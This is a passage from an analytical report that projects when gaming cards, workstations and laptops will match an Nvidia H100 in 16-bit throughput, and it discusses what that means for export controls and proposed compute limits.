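Reasonable changes to the method move the second date by several months. With the standard 2080 Ti instead of the Founders Edition, the doubling time is 3.0 years. Adding the 3090 Ti, a faster version of the 3090 that Nvidia released in March 2022, makes it 3.2 years, and comparing only the first card with the last makes it 3.4. These doubling times put parity between autumn 2031 and summer 2032.

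The estimate is more uncertain than the agreement between these variants suggests, because they all include the 4090's leap. A series that starts with the 3090 doubles every 2.8 years, because the leap then makes up more of the period. The two smaller steps alone give a doubling time of 6.5 years. If Nvidia never repeated a leap of that size, its gaming cards would not match the H100 until about 2039.

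### The delay of the RTX 60 series

The smooth curve does not account for launch dates. Nvidia has announced no date for its next series, the RTX 60, and most of what outsiders believe about the series comes from kopite7kimi, an anonymous leaker on X.

In January 2026, a leaker expected Nvidia's RTX 60 cards in the second half of 2027, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 60 Series May Tap Rubin GPU Architecture But When?*. In September the same leaker called them "a product from 2028" and wrote that Nvidia had "postponed again". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* reported the change. An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the company doesn't comment on rumours or unannounced products.

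The latest leak is slightly more encouraging but gives no date. TechRadar's *Rumor claims Nvidia RTX 6000 GPUs are underway* reported that, around the beginning of December, the same leaker wrote that "at least there are some schedules now". (TechRadar calls the RTX 60 series "RTX 6000".) Clubic's *RTX 60* (2026) points out that these schedules could restore a 2027 release or simply confirm 2028.

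The leaker's record is good enough to take the delay seriously. According to Clubic, the leaker gave the correct number of general-purpose cores and amount of memory for the 5090 more than three months before Nvidia announced it, and was wrong only about the power, giving 600 watts instead of 575. Nvidia also has a plausible reason for a delay, because it earns more from data-centre chips, which compete with gaming cards for production capacity and scarce memory. It planned no new gaming card for 2026.

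A 2028 launch would leave more than three years between generations, up from about two. The projections below assume that the next flagship goes on sale in mid-2028.

### Which generation reaches parity

To match the H100, the next flagship would need to be 4.7 times as fast as the 5090, which is twice the largest gain in the series. A larger die cannot provide this, because with the current core design and clock speed the card would need about 3,200 Tensor Cores instead of 680. The 5090's die is already 750 square millimetres, and lithography machines cannot print one larger than 858.

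A better manufacturing process will help, but probably not enough. Tom's Hardware expects the new cards to move from 4N to one of the TSMC 3-nanometre processes that Nvidia already uses for its newest data-centre chips. That is likely to be a smaller step than the move from Samsung to TSMC that produced the 4090. Even an improvement as large as the 4090's would give only 486 TFLOP/s, about half an H100. If the next flagship also ran 32-bit sums at full speed, it would come within 2 percent of the H100, but there is no sign that Nvidia plans this.

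The following table extends the calculation to later generations, assuming that Nvidia returns to a two-year release cycle after 2028. All throughputs are calculated values in TFLOP/s.

| Assumed growth | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2032 | First flagship above 989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.3 years | 587 | 1,073 | 1,960 | Mid-2030 |
| Doubling every 3.1 years | 450 | 704 | 1,101 | Mid-2032 |
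| Large gain, small gain, large gain | 486 | 616 | 1,430 | Mid-2032 |
| Average gain of 54 percent per generation | 323 | 500 | 771 | Mid-2034 |

The third row repeats the gains of the 4090 and the 5090 in turn. The fourth uses the average gain of the last three generations.

The next generation of gaming cards does not match the H100 in any row of the table. For it to do so, the throughput of gaming flagships would have to double about every 1.5 years from January 2025. That is close to the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for data-centre chips, and about twice the past rate for gaming flagships.

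The rows differ mainly because the first two tie growth to time, so that a card arriving a year late should also be faster, while the last two tie it to generations. A delayed card is more likely to be the one Nvidia would have sold in 2027, because the leaks describe the same family of chips as before, and a shortage of memory or factory capacity does not improve a chip. A faster card would be reasonable to expect if Nvidia used the extra year to improve the design or wait for a better manufacturing process. The generation after it might still benefit from the delay, because manufacturing will have improved.

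To match the H100 in 2030, gaming cards would need two consecutive generations that each improve performance about 2.2 times. Nvidia has achieved a gain of that size once in three generations, so mid-2032 is a better central estimate than mid-2030. This estimate also assumes a new generation every two years. If generations after 2028 come three years apart, a doubling time of 3.1 years gives only 880 TFLOP/s in mid-2031, and gaming cards would not match the H100 until mid-2034.

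### When people would own such cards

Even after a card that matches the H100 launches, few households might own one. In late 2026, almost two years after the 5090 went on sale, it was hard to buy at anything near its original price.

In November, TechRadar's *Lenovo and HP run out of RTX 5090 gaming desktops* found no 5090 desktops readily available in either company's US online store, and Amazon was offering a single card for $7,679.80. When the US electronics retailer Newegg restocked the cards, prices started at $6,599 with a limit of one per customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. By Cyber Monday, TechRadar's *The Nvidia RTX 5090 Founder's Edition costs $8,000* recommended a complete PC containing the card because it cost a dollar less than the card alone.

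These prices have removed gaming cards' usual advantage of cheap throughput. IAPS estimated that high-end consumer GPUs offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as data-centre GPUs. At its launch price, the 5090 cost about $10 per TFLOP/s in the base case, compared with about $30 for an H100 at $30,000. At $6,599, the 5090 costs $31.50 per TFLOP/s. The 2080 Ti cost $21 per TFLOP/s in 2018, so a buyer in November 2026 got less base-case throughput per dollar than a buyer eight years earlier.

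Shortages are temporary, and TechRadar mentions a forecast that memory prices could improve substantially in 2028. But even at list prices, flagships are expensive cards for a minority of gamers, and the cards below them are much slower. The RTX 5080, which Nvidia launched on the same day as the 5090 for $999, has a base-case throughput of 112.6 TFLOP/s, a little over half the 5090's. It needs 3.1 doublings to match the H100, so this tier would reach parity in spring 2032 if throughput doubles every 2.3 years, or in late 2034 if it doubles every 3.1 years.

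Throughput in this tier has grown more slowly. The RTX 3080 of 2020 delivered 59.5 TFLOP/s and the RTX 4080 of 2022 delivered 97.5, but the total gain from the 3080 to the 5080 was only 89 percent over 4.3 years. At that rate, throughput doubles every 4.7 years and matches the H100's around 2040. This forecast is weak because it rests on only three cards, but it suggests that the flagship's date is a poor guide to the rest of the range.

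Cheaper cards may also come out later. Niederste-Berg reports in *NVIDIA priorisiert KI-Rechenzentren* that an insider thinks the RTX 6060, a mass-market card, might not appear until 2029, a year after the first card of its generation. Many owners also keep a card for several years before replacing it. A limit at the level of one H100 would therefore affect a small group of enthusiasts in the early 2030s, and most gamers considerably later.

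### The RTX 4090 and the US export limit

In October 2023, the US government tightened its controls on exporting advanced chips to China and some other countries, and set one threshold at a TPP of 4,800. The controls were aimed at data-centre chips, but the RTX 4090, a gaming card, also exceeded that threshold. Its highest dense 8-bit rate is 660.6 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,285 (660.6 × 8).

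The 4090 crossed the threshold because TPP uses the rate that gives a chip its highest score. At its base-case throughput, the card would score 165.2 × 16 = 2,643, just over half the threshold. A rule based on TPP can therefore cover gaming cards well before they match an H100 in the base case.

Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, a reduced version for the Chinese market that was evidently designed to fit the rule. It has 14,592 general-purpose cores, 11 percent fewer than the RTX 4090's 16,384. If Nvidia cut the Tensor Cores by the same proportion and left the clock speed unchanged, the card's TPP is about 4,710, which is 2 percent below the limit.

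Under the rules that IAPS described, a card above the threshold could still reach China legally in some cases. Exporters of high-end consumer GPUs needed a licence, but the cards qualified for a special exception because they were not "designed or marketed for use in data centers". The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, could refuse the exception. The description predates the 5090, and export rules change often, so it may not match the law of December 2026. The 5090 has a TPP of 838 × 8 = 6,704, which is 40 percent above the 2023 threshold.

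### Whether makers would build to a limit

The 4090 D shows that a maker will slow down a gaming card to keep a market. A single 11 percent cut in throughput would delay parity by only about five months if throughput doubles every 2.3 years, or about six if it doubles every 3.1. A fixed ceiling would matter much more, because each generation would have to give up a larger share of its speed. A version of the 5090 kept below a score of 4,800 would lose 28 percent, and no card under that ceiling could ever reach the H100's score of 15,824.

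But the ceiling applied only to some countries. Nvidia kept selling the full 4090 elsewhere and then released the 5090, so the rule split its product range without slowing its fastest cards. A worldwide agreement would leave no unrestricted market to design for. MIRI's draft, though, applies its threshold of 16 H100-equivalents to a whole cluster, and no single gaming card comes near that. Makers would have little reason to slow their cards unless the agreement also set a limit for each chip.

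Governments might add such a limit as gaming cards improve. IAPS recommended that the US keep its distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now, because designers can work around precise technical limits. It also recommended denying the export exception to any future consumer GPU that is highly suitable for large AI workloads, and asked makers to design consumer cards that differ more clearly from data-centre chips. Buyers have reasons to resist that separation, since Chinese workshops already rebuild gaming cards with better memory or a different shape for AI work, according to reports cited by IAPS.

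Games also create demand for matrix throughput. Nvidia's cards use neural networks to sharpen images and generate extra frames, and Nvidia expects small networks to take over much of the calculation of light and materials. That forecast promotes Nvidia's own product, but the company has already built the hardware for it. So far, this demand has favoured shorter number formats. The 50 series added a 4-bit format that runs at eight times the base-case rate, while the base-case work of each Tensor Core per cycle stayed the same. A limit on 16-bit throughput alone would let makers keep raising throughput in shorter formats, but a limit in TPP would not, because the 5090's 4-bit rate gives the same score as its 8-bit rate.

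## Workstations

A single parity date for workstations would mean very little, because machines sold as workstations in 2026 range from an eighth of an H100's throughput to two and a half times as much. Small desktop computers with unified memory, such as Apple's Mac Studio, are at the low end. A desktop with Nvidia's best professional graphics card has about half the H100's throughput. Nvidia's DGX Station, which contains a newer data-centre chip, was already faster than the H100 when it went on sale.

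| Machine | Base-case throughput (TFLOP/s) | Share of an H100 | Maximum power | Price | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio with M5 Ultra | about 125 (estimate) | 13% | not stated | from $5,499 | September 2026 |
| DGX Spark | about 125 (derived) | 13% | 240 W (power supply) | $3,999 | October 2025 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 503.8 | 51% | 600 W (card alone) | not stated | March 2025 |
| DGX Station | 2,500 | 253% | 1,600 W (whole system) | from $123,251 | spring 2026 |

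### Desktops with a professional card

Nvidia's professional cards fit the same slots as its gaming cards and often use the same chips, but Nvidia sells them for engineering, film and scientific work. The fastest is the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. Nvidia's product page advertises it at 4,000 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second), which is a sparse rating for 4-bit numbers. Removing sparsity halves the figure, and each doubling of the bit length halves it again:

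- 4,000 ÷ 2 = 2,000 for dense 4-bit operations
- 2,000 ÷ 2 = 1,000 for dense 8-bit operations
- 1,000 ÷ 2 = 500 for dense 16-bit operations

Nvidia's white paper on the card gives the exact figure as 503.8 TFLOP/s with 32-bit sums. The RTX 5090 has the same chip but reaches only 209.5 TFLOP/s, mainly because it does 32-bit sums at half speed. The white paper gives no price for the professional card, but it has three times the 5090's memory and is unlikely to cost less than a 5090, for which Newegg charged $6,599 or more in November 2026.

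The white paper also covers the two previous generations, so this class has a short series of its own.

| Card | Announced | Base-case throughput (TFLOP/s) | Maximum power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | October 2020 | 154.8 | 300 |
| RTX 6000 Ada | September 2022 | 364 | 300 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q | March 2025 | 438.9 | 300 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | March 2025 | 503.8 | 600 |

The RTX PRO 6000 is 0.97 doublings short of the H100. It was released on 18 March 2025, according to HMC Tech's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Specs*. If performance doubles every 2.3 years from that date, workstation cards will match the H100 in mid-2027. If it doubles every 2.7 years, the rate given by a line fitted to the fastest card of each generation, they will match it in autumn 2027.

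The RTX PRO 6000 is less than one doubling short of the H100, so when a workstation card catches up depends more on launch dates than on the growth rate. Nvidia announced each of these cards within about two months of the gaming flagship built on the same chip design. If the next professional card also follows the gaming series, it will arrive around mid-2028, and it will need to be 1.96 times as fast as the RTX PRO 6000 to match the H100. The Ada card was 2.35 times as fast as its predecessor, but the RTX PRO 6000 was only 1.38 times as fast as the Ada card. A gain equal to the geometric mean of those two would give 909 TFLOP/s, 8 percent less than the H100.

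Some of the last gain also came from a higher power limit. The Max-Q version uses the same chip at 300 watts and is only 21 percent faster than the Ada card. Doubling the limit to 600 watts added another 15 percent. Nvidia can hardly double it again in an ordinary desktop, so the next gain must come almost entirely from a better design or manufacturing process. A workstation card could match the H100 in mid-2028, but that would require a gain close to the Ada card's. Two gains of 40 percent each would be enough to match it by mid-2030.

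These dates are for a single card, but a workstation can hold more than one. Two RTX PRO 6000s deliver 1,008 TFLOP/s, slightly more than an H100, and draw up to 1,200 watts. Three Max-Q cards deliver 1,317 TFLOP/s and draw up to 900 watts. If the whole computer counts as one device, desktops with multiple professional cards matched the H100 in spring 2025.

The top card also doesn't represent what most owners of professional cards have. DEVELOP3D's *RTX Pro Blackwell* lists seven desktop cards in the current series, down to the mainstream RTX PRO 2000. For entry-level design work, Nvidia still offers two cards from the A6000's generation.

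### Nvidia's DGX Spark

The DGX Spark is about the size of Apple's Mac mini and runs on the GB10, which combines a 20-core processor with a Blackwell graphics unit. Nvidia's specifications list 128 GB of unified memory, a 140-watt chip and up to 1 PFLOP (1,000 TFLOP/s) of 4-bit performance. This is again a sparse figure, and the same three halvings reduce it to 125 TFLOP/s, about an eighth of the H100's 989.

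Nvidia has confirmed only the first number in that chain. In a developer forum thread, *Detailed Compute Performance Metrics for DGX Spark*, a poster could not find the 16-bit rate in any documentation and wished for a white paper like the one for Nvidia's professional cards. The figure of 125 therefore depends on tests by users and reviewers.

Measurements support the 4-bit figure. Another forum post, *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)*, presents a small program that keeps all its data in the chip's registers, so that slow memory doesn't limit the Tensor Cores. The program reached about 511 TFLOP/s dense and slightly more than 1,000 sparse. Owners of GB10 machines from Nvidia, Asus, HP and Lenovo repeated the test at normal clock speeds and measured 486 to 504 TFLOP/s dense.

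StorageReview measured 207.7 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 99.8 in BF16, a 16-bit format that runs at the same speed as FP16 on Nvidia's professional cards. These are about 80 percent of the derived peaks of 250 and 125, which is plausible for real matrix multiplications. The BF16 result also shows that the chip runs at full speed with 32-bit sums. Nvidia's Tensor Cores keep 32-bit sums for BF16, and a chip that ran at half speed with them, as GeForce cards do, could not have exceeded about 63 TFLOP/s.

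A user in the first discussion ran a different test program and got a conflicting result of 213 TFLOP/s for FP16, which would bring parity forward to late 2030. This figure probably comes from an error in the program, which gave the same speed for FP8 even though FP8 should be twice as fast. The program also gave only 53 TFLOP/s for TF32, a format that runs at half the 16-bit speed on the professional cards, and that would imply about 107 TFLOP/s for FP16.

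The hardware itself gives a similar answer. The GB10 has 48 processor blocks with four Tensor Cores each and ran at about 2.6 billion cycles per second in the forum test. If its Tensor Cores do the same 256 operations per cycle as those of the RTX PRO 6000, then

48 × 4 × 256 × 2.6 billion = 128 trillion operations per second

At 125 TFLOP/s, the Spark is 2.98 doublings short of the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's DGX Spark AI mini-PC goes up for sale October 15* dates its release to October 2025. If performance doubles every 2.3 years, the Spark's successors would match the H100 in late summer 2032. The Spark has had only one generation, so this doubling time is not based on its own growth.

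That date may be too early for a machine of this size. The Spark delivers 0.9 TFLOP/s per watt of chip power. To match an H100 at 140 watts, its successor would need to deliver 7.1, about five times the H100's efficiency. The 300-watt professional cards are the closest available measure of progress at fixed power, and their throughput doubled only every 3.1 years. At that rate, the Spark's successors would match the H100 around the end of 2034. Nvidia could match it sooner with a larger machine that draws more power, but that machine would cost more.

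### Apple's Mac Studio

Apple's Ultra chips are the longest-running series of large unified-memory chips for desktops. The M1 Ultra appeared in 2022, the M2 Ultra in 2023, the M3 Ultra in 2025 and the M5 Ultra in September 2026. Apple does not publish the M5 Ultra's throughput, but Apple (2026) gives its "peak GPU compute for AI" as up to 4.5 times that of the M3 Ultra and over 6 times that of the M1 Ultra.

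An estimate is still possible, because Apple rated the eight-core graphics unit of the original M1 at 2.6 TFLOP/s in 2020. The M1 Ultra has 64 such cores, so the M5 Ultra should reach at least

2.6 × (64 ÷ 8) × 6 = 125 TFLOP/s

Apple's figures for its smaller chips are consistent with this. The M6 has more than 8 times the M1's AI compute and nearly 30 percent more than the M5, which implies about 16 TFLOP/s for the M5's ten graphics cores. At that rate, the 80 cores of an M5 Ultra would deliver about 128 TFLOP/s.

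Both calculations assume that Apple compared 16-bit speeds and that its older chips ran 16-bit arithmetic no faster than 32-bit. If Apple used an 8-bit rate for the new chips, the M5 Ultra's base-case throughput could be half as high, and parity could come 2.3 years later. On the estimate of 125 TFLOP/s, the M5 Ultra matches the Spark but came out eleven months later, so a common doubling time of 2.3 years puts parity in summer 2033, and a doubling time of 3.1 years puts it at the end of 2035.

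The series' own growth rate depends almost entirely on which chips one compares.

| Comparison | Growth | Doubling time (years) | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 Ultra to M5 Ultra | 6 times in 4.5 years | 1.7 | end of 2031 |
| M1 Ultra to M3 Ultra | 1.33 times in 3.0 years | 7.2 | about 2048 |
| M1 Ultra to M5 Ultra, without the matrix units | 1.9 times in 4.5 years | 5.0 | early 2040s |

The jump came from matrix circuits, which Apple calls Neural Accelerators, added to each graphics core in the M5 generation. The M5 Ultra has no more graphics cores than the M3 Ultra, and Apple says it is up to 40 percent faster in ordinary graphics. Dividing the 4.5-fold jump by 1.4 suggests that the new circuits alone multiplied AI throughput by about 3.2. This is a one-time gain, like the one from Nvidia's first Tensor Cores, so the 2031 date is too optimistic.

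The row without matrix units is not much more reliable, because it uses graphics speed as a stand-in for arithmetic speed, and Apple's figures for graphics speed vary. Apple's announcement of the Mac Studio (2026), published the same day, put the graphics gain at up to 1.8 times instead of 1.4, which would shrink the one-time step to 2.5 and bring parity in the last row forward to about 2037. It also put the M5 Ultra's AI performance at 9.8 times the M1 Ultra's instead of 6. The larger figure matches Apple's result for one application, reading prompts with a language model, and probably reflects more than peak arithmetic.

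The M5 and M6 both have matrix units, so comparing them avoids the jump. The M6 arrived about eleven months after the M5 with nearly 30 percent more AI compute, which corresponds to a doubling every 2.4 years. This is close to the common rate, but it reflects only one generation, and two extra cores and Apple's move to a 2-nanometre process contributed to the gain. The common rate remains the better basis for projecting Apple's machines until the Ultra series has two or three more generations with matrix units.

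Apple also gets around the limit on die size by joining two M5 Max chips, each with two dies, to make the M5 Ultra. Software treats all four dies as one processor. A Mac Studio with a single M5 Max has half as many graphics cores and, by the same estimate, about 63 TFLOP/s. It starts at $2,499, less than half the price of the Ultra model, and would reach parity one doubling time after the Ultra, around the end of 2035.

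### AMD's Ryzen AI Max

AMD's Ryzen AI Max chips go into similar small desktops. The top model of 2025, the Ryzen AI Max+ 395, has 40 graphics units. Each can do 512 dense 16-bit operations per cycle at up to 2.9 billion cycles per second, so together they reach about 59 TFLOP/s. That is half the Spark's throughput and 6 percent of an H100's. If throughput doubles every 2.3 years, this line would match the H100 in mid-2034.

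The ranking agrees with a report from a participant in the forum discussion of the Spark's 4-bit speed, who described the Spark as significantly faster than AMD's chip or a Mac Studio at processing prompts, which depends mainly on arithmetic. The estimate implies the same gap for a Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra, which had about 28 TFLOP/s, but the M5 Ultra should have closed it.

### Deskside machines with a data-centre chip

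Nvidia calls the DGX Station a deskside supercomputer. It contains a GB300, which pairs a processor with one Blackwell Ultra data-centre GPU. Nvidia's August 2026 data sheet lists a 16-bit rating of 5 PFLOPS with sparsity, so the base-case figure is half that, 2,500 TFLOP/s. One machine therefore equals about two and a half H100s, and owners can link two machines.

Starting from the 4-bit figures would be riskier here than for the Spark. The data sheet gives 20 PFLOPS sparse and 15 dense, because sparsity raises this chip's 4-bit throughput by only a third. Halving the dense rating twice would give 3,750 TFLOP/s, 50% more than the correct figure.

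Nvidia describes both the Spark and the Station as Grace Blackwell machines, but the Station has 20 times the Spark's base-case throughput. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) calculates throughput for data-centre chips in much the same way as the Spark's was calculated above. The H100's throughput is 132 blocks × 4,096 operations per cycle × 1.83 billion cycles per second, or 989 TFLOP/s. For the GB200, the GB300's predecessor, it is 148 × 8,192 × 2.062 billion, or 2,500 TFLOP/s. By the calculation above, each of the Spark's 48 blocks does only 1,024 operations per cycle.

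Buyers could get these machines from spring 2026. In March, ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA DGX Station Systems Available At Last* (2026) reported that Nvidia was preparing to deliver them, and in June Supermicro (2026) announced that its own version was generally available. Nvidia expected six makers, including Dell and HP, to offer a Windows version in the fourth quarter.

Few households will buy a GB300 workstation. BIZON's *AI Station with NVIDIA GB300 Grace Blackwell Ultra Desktop Superchip*, a seller's product page, lists a starting price of $123,251. Klotz's *Nvidia launches DGX Station with its bleeding edge GB300 Grace Blackwell Superchip* reports that the machine uses the same kinds of power connector as an ordinary PC but is rated at 1,600 watts, more than a normal American household circuit can supply continuously. Nvidia's data sheet describes it as a computer for up to seven people at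 once. Supermicro markets its version, which can be mounted in a server rack, to cloud operators, among others.

### Which machines count, and up to what price

A forecast for workstations has to start with a definition, because the choice of machine moves the date by up to a decade.

| What counts as one workstation | H100 parity |
|---|---|
| Any desktop, with any number of professional cards | spring 2025 |
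| A deskside machine with one data-centre GPU | spring 2026 |
| A desktop with one professional card | mid-2028 to mid-2030 |
| A small machine like the DGX Spark | late summer 2032 to end of 2034 |
| A Mac Studio with an Ultra chip | summer 2033 to end of 2035 |

Marketing is a poor basis for deciding which chips to control. The draft treaty's co-author expected such an agreement to cover desktop GPUs marketed for AI, and thought their performance was often within a factor of three of data-centre chips. The RTX PRO 6000 is within that range of an H100, but the Spark is eight times slower. A rule covering only chips marketed for AI would include the Spark but not the faster RTX 5090. Exempting everything sold for use at a desk would leave out the DGX Station, which is faster than most of the chips the rule was meant to control.

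Price is a better guide to how many private owners a limit would affect. At BIZON's price for the DGX Station, one H100-equivalent costs about $49,000. If throughput per dollar for whole machines grew by 40.8 percent a year from mid-2026, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for data-centre chips, an H100-equivalent would cost $20,000 in early 2029, $10,000 in early 2031 and $4,000 in autumn 2033. The last date falls within the range for the Spark, which costs about $4,000 today. The calculation is rough because the DGX Station, which matches about three H100s, is sold only as a whole machine, and the growth rate comes from chips alone.

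The limit must also specify which price it applies to and when. TechRadar's *Project Digits is now DGX Spark* reported that Nvidia raised the Spark's price from an expected $3,000 to $3,999 before it went on sale. The M3 Ultra version of the Mac Studio started at $3,999 in 2025 and cost about $5,300 by the time Apple replaced it, according to GamerTech's *Apple's Mac Studio Gets M5 Max and M5 Ultra Chips* (2026). Under a $5,000 limit, it would have counted as a household machine at launch but not a year later. The M5 Ultra model starts at $5,499, and T3's *New Apple Mac Studio goes straight to M5 Max and M5 Ultra* (2026) gives a maximum price of $18,299 with options. A forecast for machines that individuals commonly own should therefore use the launch price of the cheapest version with the full graphics unit, in the dollars of a stated year.

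## Laptops

The fastest laptops on sale in December 2026 have about an eighth of an H100's throughput in the base case. If the throughput of the fastest laptops doubles every 2.3 years, new models will match the H100 in 2032 or 2033. If it grows at the slower pace of Nvidia's gaming flagships, they will match it between late 2034 and early 2036. The later dates are more likely, because a laptop cannot get faster by drawing more power. Ordinary laptops are several times slower and will probably not match the H100 until about 2040.

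Laptops run AI on three kinds of hardware. Gaming laptops have a discrete GPU, a separate graphics chip with its own memory. Other laptops have an integrated GPU, which sits in the same package as the main processor and shares its memory. Many new laptops also have a neural processing unit (NPU), a small circuit block that runs neural networks on little power. The ratings in advertisements for "AI PCs" usually describe the NPU.

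| Laptop hardware | Kind | Base-case throughput (TFLOP/s) | Share of an H100 | Power | On sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 Laptop | discrete GPU | 114 (from the rating) | 12% | 95–150 W | spring 2025 |
| Nvidia RTX Spark | integrated GPU | about 125 (derived) | 13% | 45–80 W (reported) | October 2026 |
| Apple M5 Max | integrated GPU | about 70 (estimate) | 7% | about 80 W (brief GPU peak) | March 2026 |
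| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 | integrated GPU | 61 (calculated) | 6% | 45–120 W | third quarter of 2026 |
| AMD Ryzen AI 400 | NPU | up to 30 (derived) | 3% | not stated | 2026 |
| Apple M5 | NPU | 19.6 (measured) | 2% | not stated | October 2025 |

### The RTX 5090 Laptop

Nvidia advertises the laptop version of the RTX 5090 at 1,824 AI TOPS. As with the desktop card, this is a sparse rating for 4-bit numbers, 16 times the base-case rate:

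1,824 ÷ 16 = 114 TFLOP/s

The conversion is correct, but the rating implies a higher clock speed than Nvidia lists for the chip. According to UltrabookReview, the chip has 82 processor blocks, each with four Tensor Cores that do 128 base-case operations per cycle. To reach 114 TFLOP/s, they would have to run at 2.7 billion cycles per second, but the maximum boost clock in Nvidia's table is 2.16 billion. At that speed the chip delivers 91 TFLOP/s, and at 1.6 billion, the lowest boost clock in the table, it delivers 67. The ratings of Nvidia's five cheaper laptop GPUs also imply higher clocks than the table lists. Graphics chips can briefly exceed their listed boost clock, so the chip may reach 114 TFLOP/s for short periods, but 91 is the fairer comparison with the H100, whose 989 TFLOP/s is based on its normal boost clock.

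The desktop 5090 delivers 209.5 TFLOP/s, about twice as much as the laptop 5090, because it has a larger chip and a higher power limit. The desktop card has 680 Tensor Cores and can draw 575 watts. The laptop part uses a smaller chip called GB203, has 328 Tensor Cores and draws at most 150 watts, or 175 when the laptop diverts 25 watts from the rest of the system. 3DTested describes the laptop part as almost mirroring the desktop RTX 5080, and their ratings are nearly the same, at 114 TFLOP/s for the laptop part and 112.6 for the desktop 5080.

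Laptop makers choose the GPU's power limit, so two laptops with the same GPU can run at different speeds. A thin model limited to 95 watts may be about a quarter slower than a thick one limited to 150 watts, if the GPU's lowest boost clock applies at 95 watts and its highest at 150.

### Chips with integrated graphics

Nvidia's RTX Spark is the newest of these chips. Nvidia (2026) announced it in June, with up to 128 GB of unified memory and up to 1 petaflop of AI compute, for Windows laptops as thin as 14 millimetres. Chiappetta (2026) reports in *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks* that the first models went on sale on 16 October.

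Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* identifies the chip as the GB10, which also powers the DGX Spark desktop. The same three halvings therefore reduce its advertised petaflop to 125 TFLOP/s. This is slightly more than the laptop 5090 delivers, although RTX Spark's advertised figure is only a little over half as high, because GeForce chips run at half speed with 32-bit sums and the GB10 apparently doesn't. If Nvidia gave the laptop version the GeForce restriction, its throughput would be about 63 TFLOP/s.

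The RTX Spark looks much weaker in graphics tests. Tom's Guide's *I benchmarked Nvidia's RTX Spark* found that it performs about as well as an RTX 5070 laptop, whose rating converts to only 50 TFLOP/s. But frame rates are a poor guide to matrix throughput, because games depend mostly on general-purpose circuits.

A thin laptop probably can't sustain 125 TFLOP/s. The DGX Spark's chip may draw 140 watts, while WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils RTX Spark Platform at Computex 2026*, a fairly weak source, lists 45 to 80 watts for the laptop chip. At the DGX Spark's efficiency, 80 watts would supply only about 71 TFLOP/s. Chips usually do more work per watt at lower clock speeds, so the sustained figure probably lies between 71 and 125 TFLOP/s. Windows Central's *Absolutely everything I learned while testing RTX Spark for a week* also lists a cheaper variant with 5,120 general-purpose cores instead of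 6,144, which would reach about 104 TFLOP/s at the same clock speed.

The estimate for Apple's M5 Max rests on better measurements, though of a different chip. *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5* (Zakharko, 2025) tested an iPhone 17, whose graphics cores have the same new matrix circuits. The test repeatedly multiplied small matrices held in the chip's fast local memory, so that slow main memory would not limit the circuits' speed. The phone's five cores reached about 7.4 TFLOP/s, which implies roughly 1,024 operations per core per cycle. They were equally fast with 16-bit and 32-bit sums, so the estimate does not need to be halved for 32-bit sums.

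For a laptop chip with 40 such cores at 1.75 billion cycles per second, the calculation gives

40 × 1,024 × 1.75 billion = 72 trillion operations per second

Zakharko rounded this to 70 TFLOP/s months before Apple (2026) announced the M5 Max, and he guessed the clock speed. Apple's performance comparisons imply about 63 TFLOP/s for the same chip. Using one figure instead of the other changes the date of parity with the H100 by only about four months.

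AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 has 40 graphics units, and Wccftech's *AMD Pushes Ryzen AI MAX 400 ‘Gorgon Halo’ to 192GB Memory* gives their clock speed as 3.0 billion cycles per second. At 512 operations per unit per cycle, that makes 61 TFLOP/s, about 3 percent more than the 2025 model's 59.

### Neural processing units

Laptop advertising focuses heavily on NPUs, but they contribute little throughput. Mujtaba reports in *AMD Ryzen AI 400 Laptop CPUs Launch* that the best NPU in AMD's mainstream 2026 range reaches 60 TOPS. Makers normally rate NPUs in 8-bit integer operations, so the base-case figure is at most 30 TFLOP/s, and lower if the NPU handles 16-bit numbers at less than half the 8-bit speed.

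Apple's NPU, the Neural Engine, runs 16-bit arithmetic. *Across the chip family*, a chapter of a technical guide to the unit, reports 19.6 TFLOP/s on an M5. In *M5 Max*, Weinbach (2026) reports 19.9 TFLOP/s on that larger chip. He had an AI model write and run the tests, and he treats the result as a rough indication. He also reports that the Neural Engine is fast on large, regular matrix multiplications and much slower on small or changing ones.

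NPUs are more interesting for their efficiency than for their speed. *ANE, GPU, and CPU*, another chapter of the guide, reports that the Neural Engine in an M1-generation chip multiplied large matrices at 3.6 TFLOP/s, half the GPU's speed, but did four times as much work per watt. That works out to about 5 watts for the NPU and 38 for the GPU. Laptops might therefore reach parity sooner if makers built much larger NPUs. But the NPU's advantage has probably shrunk, because Apple has since added matrix circuits to its GPUs. Zakharko found that these circuits made 16-bit matrix work about four times as fast at the same clock speed.

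A laptop could also use its GPU and NPU at once. The M5 Max's GPU and NPU have a combined nominal speed of about 90 TFLOP/s, which would bring parity with the H100 forward by ten months if performance doubles every 2.3 years, but they would have to share cooling.

### Parity dates from the trend

The next table uses two doubling times, the common 2.3 years and the 3.1 years fitted to Nvidia's desktop gaming flagships. The starting dates are the release dates in the first table. For the laptop 5090, the date is the end of March 2025, because 3DTested expected it in shops in March and April.

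| Laptop hardware | Doublings needed | Parity at 2.3 years | Parity at 3.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 Laptop, from its rating | 3.12 | spring 2032 | late 2034 |
| RTX 5090 Laptop, at its listed boost clock | 3.45 | early 2033 | end of 2035 |
| RTX Spark | 2.98 | late summer 2033 | early 2036 |
| M5 Max | 3.82 | around the start of 2035 | early 2038 |
| Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 | 4.01 | autumn 2035 | early 2039 |
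| Ryzen AI 400's NPU | 5.04 | 2037 | 2041 |

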